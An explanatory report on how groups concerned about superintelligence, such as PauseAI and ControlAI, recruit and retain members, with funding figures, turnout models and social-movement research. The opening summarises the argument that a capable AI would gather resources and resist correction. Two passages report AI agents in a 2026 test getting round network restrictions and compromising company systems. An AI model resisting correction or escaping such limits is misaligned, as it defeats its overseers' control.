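# How communities concerned about superintelligence recruit people and keep them involved

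## The people and organisations concerned about superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. No publicly known system meets that description, but some researchers, campaigners and members of the public believe that companies could build one within years or decades, and that it could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Since about 2000 they have set up mailing lists, research institutes, training programmes, campaign groups and local chapters, all of which depend on recruiting people and keeping them involved.

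The best-known version of the argument that AI could cause human extinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Applied to today's systems, it goes roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell from the result what the system will aim at in situations unlike its training. Even if its aim differs only slightly from the one they intended, the system will usually achieve that aim better with more computing power, money and influence, and worse if someone switches it off. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist correction, even without malice toward people. Developers can notice and repair faults in a weak system, but they might not get a second chance with one that plans better than they do.

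People could also lose control permanently without dying. Companies, armies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI because their rivals do, until nobody can take the decisions back. This is called gradual disempowerment. Da Rui and Fournes, two organisers of the campaign group PauseAI, argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a long appeal to funders, that AI companies worry too little about it.

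Some sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Others doubt that a trained system would hold any aim firmly enough to fight for it. Much depends on whether dangerous failures would appear first in systems weak enough to correct. In July 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, AI agents in an internal test got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. This could be a sign that people are already losing control of AI, or the kind of early warning that sceptics expect to arrive in time.

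Fear of superintelligence has spread well beyond specialists. In Yeni Şafak's report, a 33-year-old marcher told the news agency Anadolu that a superintelligence could "extinguish human life in its quest to attain further power", which is Bostrom's argument. In autumn 2026, 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, according to figures from the pollster David Shor that Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, relayed in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. That statement is easy to agree with, and the same voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues by importance. Many people share the worry but few of them act on it, and recruiters try to get more of them to do so.

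### Two routes into the community

The professional route leads to a job at a research institute, a think tank, a government body or an AI company. A student joins a university reading group, takes a part-time course on AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm), wins a fellowship that pairs newcomers with an experienced researcher, and then applies for jobs. Some organisations exist to move people along this route, such as BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and Kairos, which supports university groups and research mentoring. Places are scarce, and many applicants get no further than the course.

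The citizens' route requires no qualifications. People sign petitions, email legislators, march or attend local meetings, usually unpaid and alongside other work. A software developer who volunteers for PauseAI explained the appeal in a comment under da Rui and Fournes's post. He wrote that he "could not work in AI safety" but could organise, run social media and do outreach. An Australian maths teacher gave a similar reason in the same thread. Having neither technical skills nor capital, the teacher started writing to politicians and became a founding director of PauseAI Australia.

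Some people have done both technical AI work and campaigning. PauseAI UK describes its director, Joseph Miller, as a researcher with more than four years in technical AI safety who is doing a doctorate at Oxford, and Fournes, who now runs PauseAI, spent about ten years in deep learning. In Germany, PauseAI looks for leaders of new local groups partly among people already in AI safety circles. However, a PauseAI organiser told a reader that prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from its advocacy to protect a middle position. Bengio may see it differently.

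### From mailing lists to street protest

The professional side is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. The people around it argued on mailing lists, later on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky launched. During the 2010s effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, brought in students and wealthy donors. Most of this activity was writing and research, and hardly anyone tried to organise the general public.

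That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. The same year Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, started PauseAI on the chat platform Discord. According to da Rui and Fournes, he recruited the first members online and the group held weekly calls. Individual volunteers then began handing out flyers or approaching politicians in their own countries, and some of those efforts grew into national groups. A handful of people came to the first protest, in May 2023. Whether a group lasted depended partly on luck, and some ended because one or two volunteers got busy or left.

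For its first two years PauseAI ran almost entirely on unpaid work. In 2025 it advertised four paid posts, and that December it replaced a loose leadership of around twenty people with a small paid executive team under Fournes. Other campaigns had started by then, including Pull the Plug in Britain. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported that Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in late 2025 to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Pull the Plug's supporters include people mainly worried about jobs, art or democracy. It organised a London march with PauseAI in February 2026.

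### The vocabulary of taking part

Campaigners use words such as "member" and "supporter" loosely, so their claims are hard to compare. Five terms need fixed meanings, and a neighbourhood campaign to save a library can illustrate them all.

A **first commitment** is a person's first recorded act of support, such as signing a petition, making a pledge, signing up or attending an event. A resident makes one when she signs the library petition at her front door. An **active member** is someone who has done at least one task for the group within a stated recent period. If that period is three months, a resident who spends a Saturday on the campaign's stall counts as active until three months pass without another task. **Retention** is the share of people who joined in the same period and are still active after a given time. If forty residents join in January and ten are still active in July,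 retention at six months is 25%.

**Mobilising** means getting many people to perform an action once, usually by making it easy. For example, a campaign might email every resident a ready-made letter to send to the council. **Organising** means building relationships and skills so that members take responsibility and recruit others. The campaign might ask a resident to run the Saturday stall, show her how, and encourage her to bring in two neighbours. Da Rui and Fournes take this contrast from the political scientist Hahrie Han, citing her 2014 book for the view that groups gain deeper and longer-lasting power when they develop their members' abilities.

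On 3 October 2026, online video creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers asked their followers to sign a call for a global AI slowdown, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backed the campaign. This was mobilising on a large scale, with each signature a first commitment. The subscriber total counts people once for each creator they follow. It measures how many might have seen the request, but not how many signed or how many of those ever did anything else.

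### The main campaign organisations

The American activist Bill Moyer argued that a movement needs four kinds of people: citizens who make a concern respectable, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force an issue through defiance, and change agents who organise everyone else. Da Rui and Fournes place PauseAI among the change agents and ControlAI among the reformers. They concede that the scheme is a rule of thumb, and the organisations overlap more than it suggests.

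**PauseAI Global** wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Its leaders see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better means if one emerged, but they think a movement needs a single clear demand. The legal body is a Dutch foundation, which PauseAI says was established on 13 February 2024. A federation of national groups shares common founding documents, but each group otherwise runs its own affairs, and PauseAI says many have their own websites and legal entities. The global team trains volunteers at conferences called PauseCon and coordinates campaigns in which supporters in several countries email their representatives. The national groups stage most of the protests.

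**PauseAI US** shares PauseAI's name and most of its demand, but has its own leadership under Holly Elmore. It registered in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI, three weeks before the Dutch foundation existed, so it did not begin as that foundation's legal branch. PauseAI US says it builds a grassroots movement to make public demand for a slowdown visible, and lobbies lawmakers. In 2026, its development director counted three employees, including himself. Relations between the two organisations have since broken down publicly, judging by the title of a LessWrong post, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. People who see "PauseAI" in the news may still not know which organisation is meant.

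ControlAI wants a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, which goes further than a pause. It declines to support measures that do not reduce the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres. Its staff brief legislators, and its online tools help constituents write to them. By its own count, it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages. It now also invites supporters to join local Citizens Chapters, so its work extends beyond the reformer's role. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cited ControlAI when he questioned PauseAI's claim to be the only group building a movement across continents.

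Torchbearer Community is a grassroots network that tries to coordinate people and groups who would otherwise work separately. Its main project is preventing AI catastrophe. Members contact legislators personally and support local groups. The network also builds software, including MicroCommit, a website that presents users with small requests for action. Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* credits the tool with 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". Some of those may well be among ControlAI's 195,000, so adding the two totals could count some messages twice.

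**Stop AI**, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, comes closest to Moyer's rebels. It has demanded a permanent ban on superintelligence and relied on civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, tactics that other campaigners have been careful to avoid.

The newest of the six, Humans in Control, is focused on the 2028 American presidential election. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and on 10 August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director. The group wants candidates of both parties to commit to AI safeguards. In the longer run, it wants a verifiable international agreement that no one will develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. It consists of two linked bodies under American tax law: a charity that pays for public education and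 volunteer training, and a second body that can pay for work aimed at candidates, which the charity may not fund. So far the group has mostly recruited volunteers and trained some of them to lead teams. It says it is too early to judge whether they will stay.

### Money

PauseAI has operated on little money. Da Rui and Fournes put its total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, or about $200,000 a year. This excludes a great deal of unpaid labour, including two years of full-time work by Fournes. They estimate that the executive team needs at least $300,000 a year to continue, and that PauseAI would need about $1 million to grow as planned.

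PauseAI US has also been short of money in some years. Elmore (2024) wrote in *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large backer of AI safety, had given her organisation nothing in its main grant round. The Future of Life Institute later listed a $200,000 grant to the organisation in *PauseAI US* (2026).

Research and training receive far more money than groups such as PauseAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allotted about $29 million to AI work in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant to one research institute in October 2026, nearly forty times what PauseAI reports for its entire existence. In September 2026 the investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, largely to support talented people and nonprofit organisations in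 AI safety, according to the GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026). These amounts are not strictly comparable, because one is a year's giving, one a single grant and one a promise, and research needs salaries and computing power that a volunteer meeting does not. Even so, someone on the professional route can reasonably hope for a stipend or a salary, while most people on the citizens' route are unpaid.

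When da Rui and Fournes published their appeal in mid-2026, PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October. PauseAI then told a reader that a significant donation should extend this by two months, to about December, and that the organisation would go back to being run by volunteers if the money ran out. No later public account of its finances had been found by late November 2026, so it is unclear whether it has closed the funding gap.

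PauseAI's national chapters depend on the global organisation to different degrees. PauseAI Australia's volunteers say they could carry on without it. PauseAI UK has paid staff and more to lose. Miller put its costs at around £100,000 a year, all of which PauseAI Global had covered, and wrote that this support would end in mid-2026 as national groups began to raise their own funds. In an undated appeal, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for about three months. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that the chapter still brought hundreds of people to a protest in London on 21 November.

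## Counting who joins, who acts and who stays

Many people worry about AI but few act on that worry, which is not unusual in politics. Researchers have studied where people drop out between worrying and acting, and a group can learn this about its own supporters if it keeps the right records.

### Four steps to taking part

In the early 1980s NATO planned to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The Dutch peace movement campaigned against the plan and held a mass demonstration in The Hague on 29 October 1983, a date recorded by Tielen (2021), in *Voordat de bom(b) valt*, a thesis on the British and Dutch peace movements. Klandermans and Oegema, two researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, used survey data on the demonstration in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987). They divided the path to taking part into four steps:

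1. The person sympathises with the movement.
2. The movement reaches the person with an attempt to recruit them.
3. The person becomes motivated to go.
4. The person overcomes any barriers, such as illness or work.

Someone who stays at home has stopped at one of these steps, and organisers need a different response for each. An argument about missiles may persuade an opponent, but it won't help a supporter who has to work that day. Klandermans had earlier distinguished consensus mobilisation, which means persuading people to support a movement's aims and methods, from action mobilisation, which means getting those supporters to take part.

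According to *Micromobilization*, a university teaching chapter on how people join movements, 74% of the people in the sample opposed the missiles, but only 4% went to the demonstration. Out of every 100 people, 26 stopped at the first step. If all the marchers opposed the missiles, another 70 dropped out over the remaining three steps, and only about 5% of opponents marched.

Even so, 4% is a high turnout. Klandermans (2015) pointed out in *Collective Action* that mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. He cited surveys from 2002 to 2010 in which 6–7% of people in 16 European countries reported joining a lawful demonstration in the previous year, while about 25% had signed a petition. An AI group that collects signatures can expect far fewer marchers than signatures, even if it organises the march well.

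### Participation as a product of probabilities

The four steps can be written as a multiplication:

P(takes part) = P(sympathises) × P(reached, given sympathy) × P(motivated, given sympathy and reach) × P(overcomes barriers, given all three)

Each probability after the first applies only to people who got through the earlier steps. In the Dutch case, the first probability was 0.74 and the product of all four was 0.04, so the product of the last three was about 0.054. If those three had been equal, each would have been about 0.38. A campaign can therefore get more than a third of people through each step and still lose about 95% of those who agree with it.

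Two imaginary towns show why organisers need to know the rate at each step as well as the turnout. Each town has 1,000 sympathisers, of whom 60 decide to go to a march and 50 turn up. But only 100 sympathisers hear about the march in the first town, compared with 900 in the second. If new people responded like the others, telling another 100 would add 50 marchers in the first town but only five or six in the second, where there would be no sympathisers left to tell. The second town's organisers would do better to find out why so few people who heard about the march decided to go.

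The rates also affect one another. Organisers usually reach their keenest contacts first, so people reached later may respond less often. Motivation also depends on how many others people expect to turn out. Klandermans called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who expect a small turnout stay away and make it smaller. A larger march can raise the motivation rate for the next one, an effect that a calculation with fixed rates leaves out.

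A study of residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania gives some idea of how the losses divide. After an accident there in March 1979, more than 150,000 people temporarily left their homes. Local residents then formed a group to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Walsh and Warland (1983) found that only 13% of the residents who agreed with those goals took part in the group's activities, as *Micromobilization* reports. The others gave their reasons, which fit the last three steps fairly well:

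- **Not reached (34%).** 26% did not know that the group existed, and 8% said that nobody had invited them.
- **Not motivated (27%).** 9% opposed joining any group, 6% disagreed with its tactics, 5% felt politically powerless, 5% thought others could do the work, and 2% found the issue too technical.
- **Facing barriers (25%).** 18% mentioned family and personal preoccupations, and 7% economic pressures.

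The remaining 14% gave other reasons, including 4% who denied that the problem was serious. This grouping is approximate, since "family preoccupations" can be a polite way of saying someone did not want to come. There is less room for doubt about the 26% who had never heard of the group. They lived near a damaged reactor and shared the group's goals, so few people had a stronger reason to notice it. AI campaigners who blame low turnout on apathy may be overlooking supporters who have never heard of them.

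The main theoretical objection to the model is about the order of its steps. *Rethinking Social Movement Micromobilization* (Ward, 2016) reviews a long-standing account that it calls the "affinity-initiated model", in which recruitment begins with agreement, and argues that social ties affect people differently at different steps. The teaching chapter describes interviews with 34 women, only eight of whom had become involved on their own initiative. Many of the women said a change of belief had led them to join, but for most of these the change came after they had met other participants. A group that approaches only people who already agree with it would miss recruits like these. The four steps still work as a checklist of what must be true by the day of a march, even if people reach them in a different order.

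### People who intend to act but do not

Oegema and Klandermans returned to the missile campaign in *Why Social Movement Sympathizers Don't Participate* (1994), a study of a national petition against the missiles. They used surveys from before and after the petition campaign to compare what people intended to do with what they did. The dataset *Tekenen voor vrede 1985-1986* ("Signing for peace"), which probably underlies the paper, covers respondents' views on the missiles and the petition, the views of people around them, and how they were asked to sign.

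*Micromobilization* distinguishes two kinds of loss. Erosion is when a person stops supporting the campaign, and nonconversion is when a person keeps supporting it but never acts. It reports that 18.2% of the people who at first intended to sign had changed their minds several months later. Of the rest, 14.8% did not sign.

These percentages have different bases, so adding them would overstate the loss. Out of 1,000 people who intended to sign, 182 changed their minds. About 121 of the remaining 818 never signed, which leaves 697. So roughly 70% signed, assuming that nobody signed after changing their mind.

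Weak commitment contributed to both kinds of loss. People who changed their minds also tended to lack support from those around them, while people who still intended to sign but didn't tended to lack contact with others who had signed. In her course notes *Soc 924* (2014), the sociologist Pamela Oliver summarises the paper as showing that the best-connected supporters were the least likely to drop out. This is a correlation, and it may arise because keen supporters seek out like-minded friends. If these connections do cause people to follow through, a campaign would gain more from having signers ask their friends than from sending everyone another reminder.

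Three in ten of the people who intended to sign the Dutch campaign's petition did not, even though signing takes only a few minutes. Volunteering takes much longer, so a group that counts everyone who fills in a volunteer form as a volunteer is likely to overstate its strength by much more than the campaign would have by counting intentions as signatures.

### Following people from the month they joined

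The four steps end on the day of the march. A group needs a **retention table** to find out who is still involved six months later. Each row covers the people who joined in the same month and shows how many of them remain active over time.

Suppose the neighbourhood campaign to save a library, which forty people joined in January, held two more recruitment drives, in April and June. Its organisers drew up this table at the end of July. All the numbers are invented.

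| Joined in | People who joined | Active after 1 month | Active after 3 months | Active after 6 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 40 | 20 (50%) | 14 (35%) | 10 (25%) |
| April | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 (25%) | Too early |
| June | 120 | 36 (30%) | Too early | Too early |

The share of recruits still active after one month has fallen from 50% for the January drive to 40% for April's and 30% for June's. The campaign still appears to be doing well because each drive brought in more people than the last. It has signed up 240 people, and its active membership has grown from 20 in February to 66 in July (10 from the January drive, 20 from April's and 36 from June's). If the June drive had been the same size as January's, the organisers would have noticed the problem sooner, because there would have been fewer new members to hide it.

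The organisers can't tell from the table why this happened, but they can see which people to ask. The June recruits may have been less interested to begin with, or the volunteers who welcome newcomers may have had too many to deal with.

To make such a table, the campaign has to record when each person joined and when they did each task, and keep the same definition of "active" throughout. If it counted only stall shifts in January and added opened emails in June, retention would appear to improve without anyone doing more. People who leave have to stay in the "joined" column, since removing them would raise every percentage. Small groups also have to allow for chance. Each January recruit makes up 2.5% of that month's group, so two people on holiday could lower the figure by 5 percentage points.

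### From monthly arrivals to active members

A group that knows how many people become active each month, and how long they stay on average, can estimate its eventual size:

active members = new active members per month × average months of stay

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, says that the number of active members equals the number who become active each month multiplied by the average number of months they stay. If 50 people become active every month and each stays for exactly four months, then from the fourth month on the group has 200 active members, made up of that month's 50 and the 50 from each of the previous three months. The rule also works when some people stay longer than others, as long as the arrival rate and the average stay remain steady.

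PauseAI receives around 200 volunteer applications a month across its national groups, according to da Rui and Fournes. If a quarter of applicants become active, that adds 50 active members a month. The quarter is an assumption for illustration, as are the lengths of stay below.

| Assumed share of applicants who become active | Assumed average stay | Active members in the long run |
|---|---:|---:|
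| 25% | 4 months | 200 |
| 50% | 4 months | 400 |
| 25% | 12 months | 600 |

With the same 200 applications a month, PauseAI could have 200 active members if they stay four months or 600 if they stay a year. To reach 600 with a four-month stay, it would need either 600 applications a month or three-quarters of its present applicants to become active, instead of a quarter. Keeping people for a year might be easier than either, though the formula doesn't account for the effort or money that would take.

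More applications might not help PauseAI much at the moment. Da Rui and Fournes say newcomers are already arriving faster than the federation as a whole can take them in, although some chapters have room. If PauseAI could absorb only 50 new people a month, doubling monthly applications from 200 to 400 would cut the share who become active from a quarter to an eighth and add no extra members. Membership might even fall if overstretched organisers had less time for existing members.

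A group can also grow for months before it learns whether the growth will last. Suppose two groups start from nothing and each gain 50 active members a month. If everyone stays for exactly four months in the first group and exactly twelve in the second, both have 200 active members after four months. The first then stays at 200, while the second reaches 600 after twelve months. Real members leave at different times, so the difference would show sooner, but fast early growth is still weak evidence that people are staying.

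The average stay can mislead organisers too. Suppose 50 people become active each month, of whom 45 leave after one month and five stay for 31 months. The average stay is four months, and the group settles at 200 active members. Of those 200, 155 are long-stayers, because they accumulate while the others pass through. Anyone who surveyed the members at a meeting would conclude that most people stay for years, when 90% leave after a month. A retention table would show this because it also counts the people who have left.

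### What the AI groups' own figures can show

For most of its history, PauseAI could not have produced such a table from participation records. Da Rui and Fournes write that it had no way of tracking participation until its first campaign using Activoice, a tool for emailing representatives. PauseAI introduced the tool after its leadership changed in December 2025, so it cannot calculate a twelve-month retention rate from these records before December 2026.

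PauseAI's count of "thousands of supporters and volunteers" combines people who may have signed something once with people who run groups. The 200 monthly applications are first commitments and measure interest reasonably well, but the number of applicants who went on to do a task would be more useful. PauseAI is setting up a database to log contacts and their responses. If it also records joining dates, PauseAI could replace the assumed quarter in the example above with a measured figure.

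PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members. Paying is stronger evidence of commitment than being on an email list, because it costs money and, if members have to renew, is repeated. Still, a count of paying members includes people who do nothing else and leaves out people who volunteer every week without paying. The French chapter also launched ten new local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026. That is fast growth, but the net gain depends on how many groups closed over the same months. In Germany, PauseAI holds a monthly call for its local groups and tracks them against performance indicators, so it may be able to work out the net gain there.

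Campaign totals are also hard to interpret because they often count actions rather than people. Da Rui and Fournes credit PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, with thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Because one person can email several representatives, that total could reflect many new supporters or a small group of very active ones. Telling which would require knowing how many people sent emails and how many of them had taken part before.

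The same problem affects the figures for the MicroCommit website. Torchbearer Community reports more than 1,500 users and 8,500 requests reviewed, an average of just under six each. That could mean nearly everyone reviewed five or six requests, which would suggest that people keep using the site for a while. It could also mean that 1,350 people reviewed one request and never came back while the other 150 reviewed about 48 each, which would suggest that the site depends on a tenth of its users. Even if every user reviewed six, they might have done so in one evening, and reviewing a request is not the same as carrying it out. Dividing the 140,000 messages to lawmakers by the number of users wouldn't help either, because ControlAI shares the credit for them.

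PauseAI UK makes the boldest growth claim, that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. It calls the trend "(very) roughly exponential", and attendance has clearly grown. When Joseph Miller began spending most of his time on the chapter, about a year before he made the claim, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The February 2026 march in London drew around 300.

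However, PauseAI UK organised that march with Pull the Plug and says the two groups were represented in equal numbers. If so, about 150 of the 300 marchers came through PauseAI. Halving the latest figure removes seven months of growth from a trend that doubles every seven months. PauseAI UK can fairly give 300 as the size of the protest, but 150 is closer to the number it brought out itself. Even that may include people who came with a friend and had no other connection to the group.

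The protest on 21 November 2026 was a chance to test the trend. It came almost nine months after the February march, so doubling every seven months would predict roughly 700 people starting from 300, or 350 starting from 150. Anews reported "hundreds", which is consistent with either prediction and also with no growth. An exact count, including how many people each organising group brought, would allow a better test.

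PauseAI UK explains the growth by supposing that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI. If those thresholds follow a bell curve, advancing AI will push more and more people past them. But the total will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so it cannot keep doubling. The explanation also covers only sympathy, not attendance, which could just as well have risen because the chapter reached more people, chose better dates or worked with a partner. PauseAI UK acknowledges that concern does not automatically turn into coordinated action.

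One of PauseAI UK's scenarios ends with a million people marching in Westminster. Even if attendance doubled every seven months without fail, growing from 300 to a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or almost seven years. In the scenario, an AI catastrophe suddenly brings in most of the crowd. The chapter would then have to keep some of those people after the march, and attendance figures cannot show how well it does this, because the same people may have come to every protest or each protest may have drawn an almost entirely new crowd.

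PauseAI UK may already be collecting better evidence through Catalyse, a platform it built where volunteers join projects, claim tasks and log their progress. If Catalyse also records when each volunteer joined, the chapter could count how many of the people who signed up in a given month were still doing tasks six months later.

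## How people are recruited

Researchers once explained activism mainly by psychology, looking for grievances or personality traits that set activists apart. In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson argued instead that many people would be receptive to any given movement, and that those who join usually know a member already. They compared how a range of movements, many of them religious, had found their recruits, and the main exception was Hare Krishna. Its members approached strangers in public places, and they had few outside friends to bring in because the movement expected converts to leave their old lives behind.

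### Friends and acquaintances

Florence Passy, who studied a Swiss development organisation, distinguished three ways that social ties (existing personal relationships) can lead to recruitment, according to Oliver's notes in *Soc 924*. Friends shape a person's identity and values long before any campaign begins, give her an opportunity to take part, and influence her decision about whether to do so. In the library campaign, a resident might grow up among keen readers, hear about the Saturday stall from a neighbour, and agree to help because the neighbour will be there too.

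According to Oliver's summary of the Dutch missile campaign, social ties were the strongest predictor of both hearing about the march and deciding to go. In *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, Walgrave and Wouters (2014) used surveys of more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations, and they treat whether people are asked by someone they know as a key influence on who takes part. But as with the petition, the link may arise because keen people seek out keen friends. Surveys of marchers also leave out people who turned down a friend's request.

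An experiment can avoid the first problem because the researchers decide who receives which prompt. Boulianne and Houle (2025) reported on one carried out in autumn 2019 with 6,290 people in the United States, Britain, France and Canada. They asked people whether they would boycott chocolate over child labour, and varied whether a friend or an organisation endorsed the boycott. A friend's endorsement made people more willing to join, though how much depended on their views about chocolate. An organisation's endorsement had no effect. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actions, as the unsigned Dutch petitions showed, but the result suggests that emails sent in an AI group's own name may recruit people less effectively than requests from friends.

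Chaeyoon Lim compared different kinds of relationship using an American survey of political participation, and found little evidence that strong ties are more effective than weak ones for recruiting activists. How the two people knew each other mattered more. According to *Soc 924*, ties formed in civic associations worked best for recruiting protesters, while ties between neighbours helped to recruit people for community activism but not for other kinds. If the same holds for AI, an organiser might have more success asking someone from her trade union branch than asking a close friend.

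### The volunteers who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, civil rights organisations brought hundreds of volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The project, called Freedom Summer, was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered in June, just as it began. Some applicants went anyway and others withdrew. Researchers had records of both groups from before they made their final choice, which is rare.

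In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared 720 applicants who joined the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights project with 241 who did not. The main differences were that participants belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants.

In a later analysis of 1,068 applications, which Oliver also summarises, McAdam found that an applicant's place in activist networks predicted participation better than ideological commitment did. Nearly all the applicants believed strongly in the cause, since they had applied to spend a summer in danger for it, so belief cannot explain why some went and others stayed at home. McAdam concluded that sympathy is necessary for participation but not enough.

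Three-quarters of the people in the 1986 comparison went to Mississippi, slightly more than the roughly 70% of intending signers who signed the Dutch petition. Going to Mississippi was much harder than signing a petition, but the applicants had already volunteered for it in writing. A group that asks for a detailed application will get fewer sign-ups than one that asks for an email address, but it may lose a smaller share of them.

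McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen studied the same applicants again in *Specifying the Relationship Between Social Ties and Activism* (1993). They objected that earlier research, including McAdam's own, had mostly counted the ties that pulled people in. An applicant's parents, partner, teachers and church could disagree about whether she should go. McAdam and Paulsen found that a strong tie to another volunteer did not by itself predict going. Applicants were more likely to go if they had a strong identity that fitted the project and the people or organisations around them supported that identity. For example, a religious student would be more likely to go if she saw the work as a Christian duty and her congregation agreed. James Kitts made the more general point in 2000 that ties can inhibit participation as well as promote it.

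This matters for AI groups because many of the people who know most about AI have colleagues, and sometimes employers, who would disapprove of a protest. It would help an organiser to know what such a person's partner and workmates think, as well as whether she knows other members.

### People who join before they believe

Many of the American anti-abortion activists studied by the sociologist Ziad Munson became involved before they held anti-abortion convictions, whereas Freedom Summer fits the more familiar pattern in which people form a conviction and then find a chance to act on it through friends. Munson recorded the life histories of 82 activists for his book *The Making of Pro-Life Activists*. In his review of the book, Jon Shields reports that about half had been ambivalent about abortion or in favour of legal access beforehand, and only 13% were "self starters" whose strong convictions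 had led them to contact an anti-abortion group. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness* gives a more detailed breakdown, with 23% pro-choice and 20% undecided at their first event.

In Munson's account, action often comes before belief. Someone goes to an event because a friend or fellow churchgoer invites her, often when her life is already changing, such as when she starts university or moves to a new town. She meets people she likes, takes on a small job, and works out what she thinks about abortion while doing it. *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, an article by Munson's own university, Lehigh, about the book, calls the finding startling, but the finding agrees with the interviews mentioned earlier in which women changed their beliefs after meeting other participants.

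Munson's percentages call for some caution. The activists were describing their past from memory, and they may have exaggerated how much their views changed because a dramatic change of heart makes a good story. More importantly, the percentages cover only people who became activists, so they don't show what share of undecided visitors go on to join. If a hundred undecided people attend a first meeting and two become activists, a sample like Munson's can include only those two.

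Even so, an AI group could easily put off people like the ones Munson interviewed. If the invitation to a first meeting says that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, curious people may assume the meeting is for those who already agree. PauseAI tells its members to let people join even if their opinions differ, as long as they share the group's goal. Munson's findings suggest also letting people come before they have decided whether they share that goal.

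### Shocks that recruit strangers

Some people join a movement without being drawn in by friends. Jasper and Poulsen (1995) surveyed anti-nuclear protesters and protesters against animal experiments about what had brought them in. Fewer of the animal rights protesters cited family, friends or previous activism. Many had instead responded to what Jasper and Poulsen call a moral shock, an event or image so outrageous that a person wants to act even without knowing anyone in the movement. A photograph of a laboratory animal can have this effect because viewers grasp a whole argument at a glance. Anti-nuclear groups recruited more through existing networks.

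The samples were fairly small. Walgrave and Verhulst (2011), in *Selection and response bias*, list 273 anti-nuclear protesters at Diablo Canyon in California in 1984, and 270 animal rights protesters in New York and 30 in Berkeley in 1988, with no known response rate. People may also misjudge why they did something. For example, a woman who remembers the photograph may forget that a friend showed it to her. Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, reviewed later research and noted that other scholars had questioned how well moral shocks work.

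Shocks and ties may recruit people for different kinds of activity. Gundelach and Toubøl surveyed 1,856 people involved in helping refugees in Denmark, whom they found through Facebook. Emotional reactions were the most important factor in recruitment for low-risk activities, while previous activism mattered most for high-risk ones. The same people often did both, but the pattern fits the earlier studies well. Outrage may be enough to make a stranger sign a petition or donate, but she probably needs some experience of activism and some people she trusts before she risks arrest.

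AI campaigners have particular difficulty using shocks to recruit people, because superintelligence can't be photographed. Real incidents are the nearest substitute, such as the one in July 2026 in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But that incident affected computers rather than people, and its connection to human extinction takes some explaining. An injury or a death caused by an AI system would be easier to picture, though it might make people angry about that product without making them worry about superintelligence.

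### Why one friend may not be enough

The sociologist Damon Centola, at first with Michael Macy, argued that people may want to see several of their contacts do something they find demanding, risky or doubtful before they do it themselves. Each extra person makes the behaviour look more respectable and less risky, and makes it less likely that someone who joins a march will be alone there. Centola calls this complex contagion, to distinguish it from the simple contagion of a rumour, which people can pass on after hearing it once.

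Suppose two volunteers want to bring people to a protest, and each has time to talk to four friends. They can talk to eight different people, or they can both talk to the same four.

| How the volunteers divide their time | Recruits if one contact is enough | Recruits if people need two contacts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eight people, one contact each | 8 | 0 |
| The same four people, two contacts each | 4 | 4 |

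Volunteers should spread out if one contact is enough to recruit someone. If it takes two, spreading out recruits no one, so they should contact the same people. Four people recruited this way can then form two pairs, and if each pair talks to four mutual friends, they will recruit eight more people.

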